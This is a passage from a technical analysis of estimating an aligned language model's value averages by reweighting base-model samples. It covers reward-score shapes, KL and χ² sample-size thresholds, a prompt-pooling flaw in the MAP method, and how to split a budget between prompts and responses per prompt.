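Recent measurements mostly describe many responses to a single prompt, and they seldom find a single bell curve. Faria and Smith scored 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems and found two overlapping bell curves, with different means and widths, under all three of their reward models. They suspect this comes from training on pairs of responses, which teaches a reward model to separate preferred responses from the rest. *BEACON* (2025) pools scores from another reward model and finds a roughly bell-shaped distribution among correct answers and another among incorrect ones, with some unusually low scores. Those low scores get almost no weight when λ is positive, but they inflate σ. The shift then looks smaller than it is relative to the bulk of the scores, so exp(−δ²) looks too favourable.

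The largest of these datasets has 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model. Using six reward models, Yano and colleagues find that correct answers score higher on average but that incorrect answers often vary more. Suppose, for example, that half of the responses are incorrect, with mean score 0 and standard deviation 1, and half are correct, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Alignment multiplies each group's share by exp(λμ + λ²σ²/2), where μ and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and then renormalises. The share of correct answers rises from 50% to 66% at λ = 1.33, then falls back to 50% at λ = 2.67 and keeps falling. ESS is 37% of the sample at the peak but only 0.16% at λ = 2.67, or about three responses in 2,000. A pilot sample of 2,000 would therefore show the improvement clearly but the later decline poorly.

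The upper tail of the score distribution matters more than the body, and the evidence about the tail is fairly reassuring. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines scores for a small Llama model on competition mathematics. The bodies of the distributions are skewed and have several peaks, but a normal tail closely fits the top 20% of scores in all nine additional examples.

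Yano and colleagues fit the three families that extreme-value theory allows for the maximum of a large sample, which correspond to light, heavy and bounded tails. They judge the fit reasonable for one model on one set of mathematics problems. A reasonable fit cannot establish whether the weights have finite variance, because the light-tailed family includes both bell curves and exponential tails. Sample size is also a limit, since even 10,000 responses rarely include a score four standard deviations above the mean, where a bell-curve assumption matters for a shift of two standard deviations.

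Skewness varies between reward models. *AdaBoN* (2025) compares three reward models on responses from the same language model. One produces strongly left-skewed scores for the vast majority of prompts, with most scores near the top of the range and a tail of low ones. Raising the average of a left-skewed score can require a very large λ, because there is little room above it.

### Why raw alignment weights are not comparable

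Multiplying a score by ten and dividing its λ by ten leaves the aligned distribution unchanged, so λ can only be interpreted alongside the scale of the score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares the scores that a set of reward models give to their shared tokens as one-word answers to a question, and finds that the scores differ widely in scale and range.

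MAP's results for OPT-1.3B show that the size of λ can be a misleading guide to how far a value's average moves. To raise a single value to the base model's 80% quantile, Wang and colleagues needed λ = 16.44 for humour, 1.27 for harmlessness and 0.72 for helpfulness. The λ for humour was about 23 times the λ for helpfulness, but the average for humour rose by 0.45 and the average for helpfulness by 0.72, each in its own units.

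Multiplying λ by σ removes the units but not the effect of shape. Here is what an 80% quantile target requires for three shapes:

| Score distribution | Shift δ | λσ | ESS/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, long upper tail | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Bell curve | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Mirror-image exponential, long lower tail | 0.78 | 3.5 | 0.40 |

The left-skewed score in the last row requires four times the λσ of the bell curve but still keeps 40% of the sample. A bell-curve score with λσ = 3.5 would keep about five responses in a million.

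The humour score seems to be left-skewed in this way. For a bell curve, λ times the rise in the average equals δ² in any units, which is 0.71 for an 80% quantile target. Wang and colleagues' reported averages give 0.52 for helpfulness, 0.91 for harmlessness and 7.4 for humour, and on Llama2-7B-chat they give 0.43, 0.65 and 4.7. Humour on OPT-1.3B also barely responds to larger weights. Its average is 2.44 at λ = 2.53 and only 2.52 at λ = 16.44, although the smaller weight comes from a palette with other targets too. The method may explain part of this flattening, since it chooses among 16 candidates per prompt and the chosen score can't exceed the best candidate's. Even so, a humour weight of 16.44 doesn't by itself mean the estimate is poor, and the shift and the ESS are more informative.

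### The cost of several values

If the values are independent under the base model, K for all of them is the sum of their separate K functions. The factors 1 + χ² therefore multiply, and so do the fractions of the sample that remain. Raising the average of one bell-curve value to the base model's 80% quantile (δ = 0.84) leaves 49% of the sample. Doing this for three independent values leaves 0.49³, or about 12%, which is 240 responses out of 2,000. Doing it for six leaves about 1.4%, or 29 responses.

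The same multiplication can happen within a single response. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the number of successes in N independent yes/no events, for which both KL and log(1 + χ²) are N times their value for one event. If alignment raises the probability of each event from 0.5 to 0.6, the effective sample size is about 96% of the actual sample size for one event, but only 2% for 100 events. Yang and colleagues show that KL also grows in proportion to length in a simplified language model whose tokens are independent. Real tokens depend on each other, but the calculation shows how a slight change in every token can add up to a large change in the distribution of long responses.

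When values are correlated, the effect depends on what the developer holds fixed. At fixed alignment weights, conflicting values reduce χ², as in the small-λ example, because the weights pull against each other and the model moves less. A developer who fixes the targets instead must raise the weights to overcome the conflict, and χ² grows. For two bell-curve values with correlation ρ, each raised by δ,

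ESS/n = exp(−2δ²/(1 + ρ))

With δ = 0.84 and a pilot sample of 2,000, the ESS is about 780 at ρ = 0.5, 490 at ρ = 0 and 120 at ρ = −0.5.

MAP's results suggest that the last case is realistic. On Llama2-7B-chat, aligning for helpfulness alone at λ = 0.69 raised helpfulness by 0.62 and lowered harmlessness by 0.31. Aligning for harmlessness alone at λ = 0.99 raised harmlessness by 0.66 and lowered helpfulness by 0.32. Dividing each change by λ gives a rough variance for the aligned value and a rough covariance with the other value, which implies a correlation between −0.4 and −0.6.

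To bring humour, helpfulness and harmlessness to the 80% quantile at once, Wang and colleagues needed λ = 2.43 for helpfulness and 2.92 for harmlessness, about three times the single-value weights. With the rough covariances above, λᵀΣλ for these two values alone is between 4.6 and 6.4. If the scores were normally distributed, the ESS of the 2,000-response pilot sample would be roughly 3 to 20. This estimate is crude because it ignores humour, and because its covariances come from choices among 16 candidates per prompt and so leave out differences between prompts.

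## How many samples are enough

A pilot sample is useful only if it contains responses like those the aligned model would write, and the KL divergence roughly determines how large the sample must be to contain them. The number of samples needed for a chosen standard error depends on the variance of the weights and is often thousands of times larger.

### The exp(KL) threshold

KL is the average of log w over aligned responses, so if log w varies little, a typical aligned response has a weight near exp(KL). If exp(KL) is 1,000, the base model produces such a response about once in 1,000 draws, and a sample of 100 will usually contain none.

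Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that about exp(KL) samples are both necessary and sufficient when log w is concentrated around its average. Let ‖f‖ be the root-mean-square value of a score f under the aligned distribution, and P_λ a probability under that distribution. If n = exp(KL + t) with t ≥ 0, the estimator that uses the exact normalised weights has a mean absolute error of at most

‖f‖ · ( exp(−t/4) + 2·√P_λ(log w > KL + t/2) )

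A truncation argument gives this bound. Split the responses at the weight a = exp(KL + t/2):

- Responses with weights up to a contribute a variance of at most a·‖f‖²/n, which is exp(−t/2)·‖f‖². Its square root is the first term.
- Responses with larger weights may be missing from the sample or may distort it, but the aligned model rarely writes them. The second term bounds their average effect.

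For the reweighted average, which divides by the sum of the weights, Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result with the same threshold.

To show necessity, suppose n = exp(KL − t). The normalised weight averages 1 under the base model, so by Markov's inequality a base-model draw has a weight above exp(KL − t/2) with probability at most exp(−(KL − t/2)). The probability that at least one of the n draws exceeds this threshold is therefore at most exp(−t/2). For large t, the sample almost certainly contains no response with a weight above the threshold, although most of the aligned model's responses have one.

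This lower bound is for the worst-case score, which is the constant 1 when the weights are exact. The reweighted average estimates constants correctly, so for that estimator Chatterjee and Diaconis use a score that is 1 when log w is at most KL − t/2 and 0 otherwise. Every sampled response then scores 1, so the estimate is 1, while the true aligned average is close to 0. Far fewer samples can be enough for a value unrelated to the weights, but a value that alignment rewards is closer to the worst case, because log w increases linearly with its score when it is the only value in the exponent.

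### How sharp the threshold is

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the difference between KL and variance with 100 independent trials. Suppose the base model succeeds in each trial with probability 0.5 and the aligned model with probability 0.7. Their formulas give a KL of 8.2 nats, which corresponds to about 3,700 samples. A rule based on variance, n = 1 + χ², gives 2.8 million. They conclude that using the variance to choose the sample size can make it unnecessarily large.

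The variance is so large because it depends on the distribution at 2λ, where the average number of successes is 84. A base-model draw reaches 84 about once in 770 billion attempts. Such draws raise the theoretical variance but are absent from nearly every real sample, so the typical error is smaller than one would expect from the variance.

But 3,700 samples are too few. The best of 3,700 base-model draws typically has 67 or 68 successes, while the aligned average is 70, so the reweighted average comes out too low. A base-model draw reaches 70 about once in 25,000 attempts. The log-weight has a standard deviation of 3.9 under the aligned distribution. Moving one standard deviation below the KL lowers the threshold from 3,700 to 77, and moving one above raises it to 180,000.

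Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, settle what happens inside this range. They study when the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches 1 over a sequence of increasingly difficult problems. They estimate the probability of a rare event with exact weights, but their setting includes the case where the event covers every response. In that case, the ratio approaches 1 if and only if w/n tends to zero for responses drawn from the aligned distribution, which means hardly any of these responses may have a weight comparable to the sample size. The truncation argument above extends the "if" part to the reweighted average of any bounded score.

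If log w has fluctuations of size s with no upper limit, this condition requires log n to exceed the KL by much more than s, so exp(KL) samples are not enough. Beh and colleagues also show that a log n much larger than the KL is enough for any distribution of log w.

A practical version of the threshold adds two standard deviations of log w to the KL before taking the exponential. For a normally distributed score, the KL is δ²/2 and the standard deviation of log w is δ, so the threshold becomes exp(δ²/2 + 2δ). About 2% of aligned responses then have weights above n. The choice of two standard deviations is arbitrary. In the 100-trial example, it gives about 9 million samples, so the variance figure of 2.8 million no longer looks excessive.

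KL and variance can give similar sample sizes. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) applies both to simulations of rare events, using a standard method that shifts the sampling distribution towards the event. As the event becomes rarer, the two sample sizes grow at the same rate. When the boundary of the event is flat, the KL sample size is 2/e, or 74%, of the variance sample size for a relative error of 100%. The two stay close because the variance of the log-weight approaches a constant in this problem.

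When scores are normally distributed, log(1 + χ²) is twice the KL divergence, so the sample size estimated from the variance is the square of the one estimated from the KL. For a yes/no score with base rate p, however, both estimates approach 1/p as λ grows.

The KL result also covers cases where the variance is infinite. With exponential scores and a shift of one standard deviation, 1 + χ² is infinite but exp(KL) is only 1.4, so the estimate can still be reasonable with a moderate number of samples.

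The theorem is much less useful for choosing a sample size for a given precision. Li and colleagues note that its error bound shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples. For a bell-curve score with δ = 2, the bound falls to 0.1·‖f‖ only at about 2.2 million samples. In the same case, if the score being averaged lies between −1 and 1, the variance calculation shows that about 5,500 samples are enough for a root-mean-square error of at most 0.1. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

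### Necessary conditions from KL and χ²

Sanz-Alonso derives necessary sample sizes from a limit on how far n weights can be from equal. If the weights sum to one, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n, and their χ² divergence is at most n − 1. Both reach their maximum when one response has all the weight. So n samples cannot represent an aligned distribution whose KL or χ² divergence from the base model exceeds the corresponding limit.

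His theorem makes the argument precise for exact weights. If n is below roughly exp(KL), then with probability at least one half, either the average weight is too high or the estimated aligned average of log w is wrong by more than a chosen tolerance. A similar statement holds when n is below roughly χ², with w in place of log w. With both tolerances set to 0.1, a bell-curve score has these necessary sample sizes:

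| Shift δ | From KL | From χ² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 45 |
| 3 | 50 | 6,700 |
| 3.5 | 217 | 173,000 |

The χ² condition is stricter because the aligned average of w is harder to estimate than that of log w. For one value, log w is the score on a different scale, so the KL condition is closer to what a developer needs when estimating that value's average. Having n above either condition's threshold does not guarantee a small standard error.

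### Rare responses

For a rare type of response, a developer usually cares about relative error. An estimate of 2 in 10,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 has a tiny absolute error but is wrong by a factor of two. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample-size threshold in this case is the exponential of a different KL divergence, one that uses the aligned distribution restricted to the rare responses.

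If all the rare responses have the same weight, this threshold is 1/p, where p is their rate under the base model. Suppose the base model gives a dangerous answer once in 100 responses and alignment reduces this to once in 10,000. If the weights are known, estimating the aligned rate with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 10,000 base-model samples, compared with about a million samples drawn directly from the aligned model. Reweighting needs fewer samples here because the base model gives the dangerous answer more often. It loses this advantage for behaviours that alignment makes more common, since the base model produces fewer examples of them.

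### Samples for a chosen standard error

For the average of an aligned bell-curve score, the earlier variance formula can be solved for n. A standard error of s base standard deviations requires

n ≈ exp(δ²)·(1 + δ²)/s²

Sampling directly from the aligned model would take only 1/s² samples to reach a standard error of s, or 400 when s = 0.05. The table compares this requirement with the two versions of the KL threshold.

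| Shift δ | exp(KL) | exp(KL + 2 s.d. of log w) | n for standard error 0.1 | n for standard error 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 3 | 160 | 640 |
| 0.84 | 1.4 | 8 | 350 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 12 | 540 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 7 | 400 | 27,000 | 109,000 |
| 3 | 90 | 36,000 | 8.1 million | 32 million |

A pilot sample of 2,000 is therefore large enough to measure the average of one normally distributed value when alignment raises that average to the base model's 80% quantile (δ = 0.84). The standard error is 0.04 in that case, but it would be about 0.37 at δ = 2.

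The 32 million in the last row is a rough figure. The variance at δ = 3 comes mostly from responses around six standard deviations above the mean, and a sample of 32 million has a 3% chance of containing a response above that level. A calculation that leaves out scores above the usual maximum gives a typical error of about 0.03 instead of 0.05, and most of that error is downward bias. The variance formula therefore overstates the number of samples needed, but not by enough to make the estimate practical.

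Aligning a model to more values increases the number of samples needed, even if the developer wants to know only one average. Suppose alignment moves several independent, normally distributed values to their 80% quantiles. Estimating the average of one of them with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 5,700 samples when there are three values and about 48,000 when there are six. With two values, it takes 2,800 samples if they are uncorrelated and 11,600 if their correlation is −0.5.

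### The largest shift a sample can show

A reweighted average cannot exceed the highest score in the sample. For n draws from a bell curve, the expected maximum is at most √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean. This bound is 3.9 for 2,000 samples and 5.3 for a million, while the typical maximums are about 3.4 and 4.9.

The KL threshold gives the same limit, since setting exp(δ²/2) equal to n gives δ = √(2 log n). At this shift, the aligned average is at the very top of the sample, so a reliable estimate requires a much smaller shift. For a standard error of 0.05, the largest measurable shift is about 0.97 with 2,000 samples and 2.4 with a million. Generating 500 times as many samples therefore extends the range by only about 1.4 standard deviations.

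Sanz-Alonso's paper unintentionally illustrates this limit. He estimated χ² for bell curves from 100 million simulated draws. At δ = 3.5, his estimate gave a necessary sample size of about 10,000, but the exact formula gives 173,000. The mean square weight depends on scores around seven standard deviations above the base mean, while the highest of 100 million draws is usually between five and six above it. If he drew from the base distribution, as the size of the shortfall suggests, his simulation missed most of χ².

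### MAP's sample-size bound

Wang and colleagues give a bound for MAP that concerns the error in the alignment weights. To find λ to within ε, they state that the pilot sample must have a size of order

n ~ 1/(λmin²·ε²)

λmin is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the value scores under the aligned distribution, not, as its name might suggest, an alignment weight. It equals the smallest variance that any weighted combination of the scores can have when the squared coefficients sum to one.

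The bound takes two steps:

1. Wang and colleagues assume that |λ·r| never exceeds a constant M and use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the reweighted averages by C/√n, where C depends only on M.
2. Changing λ changes the value averages at a rate of at least λmin. An error of C/√n in the averages therefore causes an error of at most C/(λmin·√n) in λ.

They conclude that a moderate sample suffices when λmin is not too small. But λmin cannot exceed the variance of any single score, so if a diversity score has a standard deviation of 0.1, λmin is at most 0.01 and 1/λmin² is at least 10,000. λmin is also small when two scores are nearly duplicates, or when alignment pushes a score so close to its maximum that little variance remains.

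The constant C is a bigger problem, because Wang and colleagues do not say how it grows with M. Each unnormalised weight lies between exp(−M) and exp(M). Hoeffding's inequality then gives an error of order exp(M)/√n for the average weight, which appears in the denominator and can be as small as exp(−M). Dividing the error by this minimum gives a bound on the relative error of order exp(2M)/√n, so the sample size the bound requires grows like exp(4M).

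A better argument gives a bound that grows more slowly, but still exponentially. By the earlier limit for bounded scores, 1 + χ² is at most cosh²(M), which grows like exp(2M)/4. A yes/no score can reach that limit. Suppose λ·r is M for good responses and −M for the rest, and that alignment raises the share of good responses to one half. Estimating that share with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 samples if we sample the aligned model directly, whatever the value of M. Reweighting base-model samples takes many more. At M = 3, about one base-model response in 400 is good, and the same precision takes about 10,000 samples. At M = 5, about one in 22,000 is good, and it takes about 550,000.

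M is large for the palette that raised humour, helpfulness and harmlessness together on Llama2-7B-chat. Calculated from the reported alignment weights and value averages, the mean of λ·r rose from 4.6 for the original model to 15.3 for the aligned responses. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't affect the reweighting, so the range of λ·r matters more than its absolute size. That range must be at least 10.8, so M is at least 5.4 even with the most favourable constant. At M = 5.4, cosh²(M) is about 12,000, so in the worst case allowed by the assumption, 2,000 responses give an effective sample size below one. The actual scores may be much more favourable, but the bound doesn't guarantee that 2,000 responses are enough.

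### KL divergences against the thresholds

The KL divergence of an aligned distribution is at most λ times the rise in the value average, because K(λ) is never less than λ times the base average. We can therefore use MAP's published results to calculate rough upper limits on the KL. For helpfulness and harmlessness aligned separately to their 80% quantiles, the limits are between 0.4 and 0.9 nats on the two models, or at most 2.5 samples by the exp(KL) rule. For humour, the limit is 4.7 nats on Llama2-7B-chat and 7.4 on OPT-1.3B. Even 7.4 nats corresponds to 1,600 samples, which is below 2,000, and the true KL is probably well below its limit because the humour scores appear to be left-skewed.

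Estimates for the joint palette are less reliable. The earlier bell-curve calculation for helpfulness and harmlessness on Llama2-7B-chat gave λᵀΣλ between 4.6 and 6.4. The KL is half of that, 2.3 to 3.2 nats, so exp(KL) is between 10 and 25. A pilot sample of 2,000 is far above this threshold, but the standard error of each value average would still be roughly 0.3 to 0.7 base standard deviations, compared with an intended rise of only 0.84. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take between 68,000 and 410,000 responses.

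The same threshold limits MAP's resampling step. Choosing one of 16 candidates can make a response at most 16 times as likely as under the base model, so the KL divergence for a given prompt cannot exceed log 16, or 2.8 nats. Resampling cannot produce an aligned distribution with a larger KL, however accurately MAP has estimated λ.

A developer who has already trained a comparable model can use its measured KL as a guide. A KL of 5 nats corresponds to about 150 samples, 10 nats to 22,000 and 20 nats to 490 million. The KL must be measured over the whole response, since it adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.1 nats per token, a response of 50 tokens (MAP's limit) has a KL of 5 nats. A response of 500 tokens has a KL of 50 nats, which would put exp(KL) above 10²¹.

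A trained model's measured KL can overstate the threshold for reweighting. The ideal aligned distribution has the smallest KL of any distribution with the same value averages. A trained model may also have changed its wording or format in ways that don't affect the scores, which adds to its KL but doesn't change the weights exp(λ·r).

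## Sampling prompts and sampling responses

Until now, all responses came from a single distribution p0. A real pilot sample covers many prompts, and alignment changes only the responses, since users decide which prompts arrive. Each prompt x therefore has its own aligned distribution with its own normaliser:

p_λ(y|x) = p0(y|x)·exp(λ·r(x,y)) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(λ·r) over base-model responses to x. Let m(x) be the average score of the aligned responses to x, and let E_x denote an average over prompts. The value average is then E_x[m(x)]. Alignment cannot change a prompt's weight in this average.

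### Pooled weights and per-prompt weights

There are two ways to turn the raw weights exp(λ·r) into an estimate. Per-prompt weighting divides each weight by the sum of the weights for the same prompt, then takes a plain average over prompts. Faria and Smith's four steps work this way because they handle one prompt at a time. Pooled weighting divides each weight by the sum over the whole sample.

Suppose there are two equally common prompts. Every response to the first scores 0 and every response to the second scores 1. The value average is 0.5, and alignment can't change it, because all responses to the same prompt have the same score. At λ = 2, the raw weights are 1 and 7.39, so the pooled estimate is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Per-prompt weighting gives 0 for the first prompt and 1 for the second, which average to 0.5.

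As the sample grows, the pooled estimate approaches

E_x[Z(x)·m(x)] / E_x[Z(x)]

The pooled estimate weights each prompt in proportion to Z(x), as if alignment could make high-scoring prompts more common. More data does not correct this weighting. If each response answers a separately drawn prompt, the prompt-response pairs are independent draws from one distribution, so the earlier variance formulas and effective sample size apply to the pooled estimate, but they describe how precisely it estimates the wrong quantity.

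Suppose the scores for each prompt are normally distributed with variance σ², and the prompts' base averages are normally distributed with variance τ². Alignment raises the value average by λσ², but pooled weighting predicts a rise of λ(σ² + τ²). If half of the total variance lies between prompts, the predicted rise is twice the real one. In that case, a developer who uses pooling to choose λ to reach a target rise will get half of that rise.

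Pooling usually overstates the aligned average, but it can also understate it. Suppose there are two prompts. Every response to the first scores 0.5, while a tenth of the responses to the second score 1 and the rest score 0. At λ = 3, the true aligned average is 0.60 and the pooled one is 0.57. The second prompt has the higher aligned average, but pooling gives it less weight because most of its responses score 0, which makes its Z(x) smaller.

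### The correct problem for λ

With a fixed distribution of prompts, MAP's task is to minimise E_x[KL(p(·|x)‖p0(·|x))] subject to the targets c. The derivation has three steps:

1. Give each target a multiplier λi ≥ 0. The quantity to minimise over p becomes E_x[KL(p(·|x)‖p0(·|x)) − E_p[λ·r | x]] + λ·c.
2. For a fixed λ, this splits into a separate problem for each prompt. By the identity used earlier to derive the aligned distribution, the term for prompt x equals KL(p(·|x)‖p_λ(·|x)) − log Z(x). Its minimum is −log Z(x), reached at p = p_λ.
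3. Average over prompts and maximise the result over λ ≥ 0:

g(λ) = λ·c − E_x[log Z(x)]

The derivative of g with respect to λi is ci minus the aligned average of value i, so at the maximum, the aligned average of every value with a positive weight equals its target.

Pooling replaces the last term, the average of log Z(x) over prompts, with log E_x[Z(x)], the logarithm of the average. The pooled term is never smaller than the original, and the two are equal only if Z(x) is the same for every prompt. In the two-prompt example at λ = 2, the average of the logarithms is 1 and the logarithm of the average is 1.43.

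The pooled objective is correct for a different problem, in which the developer may change the prompts as well as the responses, so it makes targets look easier to reach. For a target of 0.8 in the two-prompt example, the correct objective is 0.8λ − 0.5λ, which rises without limit because the target is infeasible. The pooled objective has a maximum at λ = 1.39, which a developer would mistake for the answer.

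### How MAP and an earlier method treat prompts

Wang and colleagues write the aligned distribution correctly in their equation 4, with a normaliser for each prompt, but their equations 5, 7 and 8 pool the prompts under one normaliser. Equation 5, the objective for λ, uses the logarithm of a single normaliser, which is averaged over prompts and responses together. Equation 7 replaces that average with a sum over all n pairs in the pilot sample, and the update rule in equation 8 normalises the weights over the same n pairs.

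The mismatch comes from the proof, which removes the prompt "for notational simplicity" and treats a single distribution over responses, for which the two objectives are identical. Wang and colleagues add that the argument extends to the conditional case without essential difficulty, but it extends to the average of logarithms, not to their equation 5. They also state in their theorem that λ is unique as long as the scores are not constant over all prompts and responses. The two-prompt example meets this condition, yet λ has no effect there.

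Huang, Li and colleagues had already derived the average of logarithms for a closely related problem in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). They maximise helpfulness with a KL penalty while requiring safety scores to rise by a chosen margin. They also show that the curvature of the objective is proportional to the average within-prompt covariance of the scores. The solution is unique unless some weighted combination of the safety scores depends on the prompt alone, which rules out the two-prompt case.

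MAP's formula for how λ responds to the targets uses the total covariance, which adds the differences between prompts to the within-prompt covariance. This makes λ look better determined than it is. MAP's sample-size bound has the same flaw. Its λmin should be the smallest eigenvalue of the within-prompt covariance, which is never larger than that of the total covariance and may be far smaller.

Huang and colleagues give another reason why prompts matter. A reward model trained on comparisons between two responses to the same prompt learns only differences in score. Adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to all its scores changes neither its predictions of those comparisons nor the aligned distribution, because exp(λ·f(x)) cancels within each prompt. This factor does not cancel when samples from different prompts are pooled, so two reward models that make the same predictions for every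 comparison can give different pooled estimates of the change. Huang and colleagues state their targets as margins over the base average, and adding f(x) does not change these margins.

### The price of normalising within prompts

Per-prompt weighting needs several responses to each prompt. The weight w is normalised within each prompt, so a prompt's estimate from J responses has the usual bias of a reweighted average, with J in place of n. Averaging over more prompts reduces the random error but not the bias.

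With J = 1, the weight cancels. The estimate for each prompt is w·r/w = r, so the overall estimate is the base average for every λ. The estimate of the objective g also fails, because it becomes λ·c minus λ times the base average, which has no maximum when the target c is above the base average. MAP's pilot sample has one response for each of 2,000 prompts, so correcting the formula is not enough, and the developer has to generate more responses per prompt.

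Suppose the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve and alignment shifts them by δ within-prompt standard deviations. The leading term of the bias, in the same units, is

−δ·exp(δ²)/J

The estimate therefore misses a fraction exp(δ²)/J of the shift. This fraction is about 13% for δ = 0.84 and J = 16. For δ = 2, it is less than 5% only if J exceeds about 1,100.

The leading term approximates the bias well only when J is much larger than exp(δ²). At δ = 1 and J = 2, it gives a bias of −1.36, which is larger in size than the whole shift, while the exact bias is −0.64. It can also understate the bias. If alignment raises the citation rate from 0.1 to 0.9 for every prompt, as in the earlier yes/no example, and J = 16, the leading term is −0.05 but the exact bias is −0.17. About 19% of prompts have no citing response among their 16, and the estimate for those prompts is zero.

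The thresholds for how many samples are enough therefore apply to J, the number of responses sampled for each prompt, not to the total number of responses. Sampling 16 responses to each of 10,000 prompts still cannot show how the aligned model responds to a particular prompt if the base model gives that kind of response only once in 1,000 samples.

### MAP's experiment on responses per prompt

MAP's resampling step chooses one of J candidate responses to a prompt. Given the candidates, the expected score of the chosen response is Σ wi·ri / Σ wi, which is the per-prompt estimate. Resampled responses therefore have the same bias as per-prompt estimates with the same J, so an experiment that measures one bias also measures the other.

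Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment with Llama2-7B-chat. They generated 1,000 responses at each of four values of J, repeated this three times, and reported the averages relative to J = 16:

| J | Humour | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.15 | −0.09 | −0.42 | 12.9 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.28 | 15.9 |
| 8 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 20.7 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32.1 |

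The standard errors of the averages are at most 0.02. Wang and colleagues conclude that J = 8 nearly matches J = 16 and is a practical compromise.

However, J = 16 is the largest value Wang and colleagues tried, and the aligned distribution is the limit as J grows. If the bias is a/J for some constant a, the bias remaining at J = 16 is a/16, which equals the difference between J = 8 and J = 16. For harmlessness, this suggests a further shortfall of 0.05. Extrapolating from J = 4 instead gives 0.09. The data are too noisy to choose between these figures, and the bias may not follow the 1/J pattern at such small J. The averages they report for resampling all use J = 16, so they may understate what the ideal aligned distribution would achieve at the same λ.

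### What soft best-of-n theory adds

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same resampling procedure and proves bounds that hold for every J. The procedure is named after best-of-n sampling, which always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

For a single prompt, let p_J be the distribution of the chosen response. A response y has probability

p_J(y) = p_λ(y)·E[ J / (w(y) + S) ]

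where S is the sum of the other J − 1 normalised weights, with expected value J − 1. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so p_J(y) is at least p_λ(y)/(1 + (w(y) − 1)/J). Taking logarithms and averaging over aligned responses, for which w has mean 1 + χ², gives

KL(p_λ‖p_J) ≤ log(1 + χ²/J) ≤ χ²/J

For scores between 0 and 1, the same inequality implies that the average score of p_J is below the aligned average by at most a fraction M/(M + J) of that aligned average, where M is one less than the largest normalised weight. In the citation example, M is 8 and the aligned average is 0.9, so with J = 16 the shortfall is at most a third of 0.9, or 0.30. The actual shortfall is 0.17.

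The paper uses a yes/no score to argue that χ²/J is the exact leading term of the KL divergence. If the base model gives a yes with probability p, its constant is

p(1 − p)(exp(λ) − 1)² / (1 − p + p·exp(λ))²

The numerator is the variance of the raw weight exp(λ·r) and the denominator is its squared mean, so the constant is χ².

The identification with χ² is right, but the bound is not exact. The paper's expansion leaves out a term of order 1/J, and as a result its approximate probabilities for yes and no add up to 1 − χ²/J instead of 1. With p = 0.5 and a yes weighted three times as heavily as a no, χ² is 0.25 and the aligned probability of a yes is 0.75. Direct calculation gives:

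| J | Probability of yes | Gap to 0.75 | KL divergence | χ²/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.056 | 0.008 | 0.063 |

For large J, the gap in the average shrinks as 1/J, but the KL divergence shrinks as 1/J² because it is roughly quadratic in small errors in the probabilities. χ²/J is therefore a safe upper limit on the KL divergence. A small KL divergence can still leave a noticeable error in the value average that a developer is trying to predict.

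### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford B responses, spread over N prompts with J responses each. Let τ² now be the variance of the aligned averages m(x) between prompts. Let v be the average over prompts of E0[w²(r − m(x))²], and let the bias be −b/J. The mean squared error of the estimated value average is approximately

τ²/N + v/B + b²/J²

The middle term depends only on the total number of responses. More prompts reduce the first term and more responses per prompt reduce the last. Substituting N = B/J and minimising over J gives

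J ≈ (2b²B/τ²)^(1/3)

A budget eight times as large should therefore double the responses per prompt and quadruple the number of prompts.

If a bell curve shifts by one within-prompt standard deviation, b is 2.7 and v is 5.4. If the variance between prompts also equals the variance within them, a budget of 128,000 responses gives J ≈ 124. The table compares three ways to divide that budget, with results in units of the within-prompt standard deviation.

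| Prompts N | Responses per prompt J | Bias (leading term) | Standard error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 32 | −0.085 | 0.017 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 128 | −0.021 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| 250 | 512 | −0.005 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The leading term somewhat overstates the bias at J = 32, but the middle row remains the best of the three. With only 2,000 responses, the formula gives about 65 prompts with 31 responses each, for a total error of about 0.16. If all 2,000 responses were to the same prompt, the standard error for that prompt would be 0.05.

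Huang and colleagues used the design in the middle row. They drew 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model for 1,000 prompts, then recomputed λ from parts of the sample. With 128 responses per prompt, λ stabilized once they used about 600 prompts, for reasonably large safety margins. With 1,000 prompts but fewer than about 100 responses to each, λ came out too large, especially for demanding margins. The bias explains the direction of this error, because an estimate that understates the effect of alignment requires a larger λ to reach the target. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses than the number of prompts. Their experiment covers only one model and one safety constraint, and it cannot show how much bias remains at 128 responses per prompt.

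To estimate the change in a value average, it is better to subtract each prompt's plain average from its reweighted average before averaging over prompts. Differences in the prompts' base levels then cancel, and τ² becomes the variance of the change across prompts. If the change has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the best split of 128,000 responses is about 460 prompts with 280 responses each, and the total error falls from 0.039 to about 0.018. To estimate the aligned average itself, the developer can add this change to a base average from a separate sample of many prompts with one response each, since a plain average has no 1/J bias.

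The standard error must treat the prompt as the unit of sampling, because responses to the same prompt share its m(x). A standard error clustered by prompt uses one number per prompt, its estimate m̂(xi):

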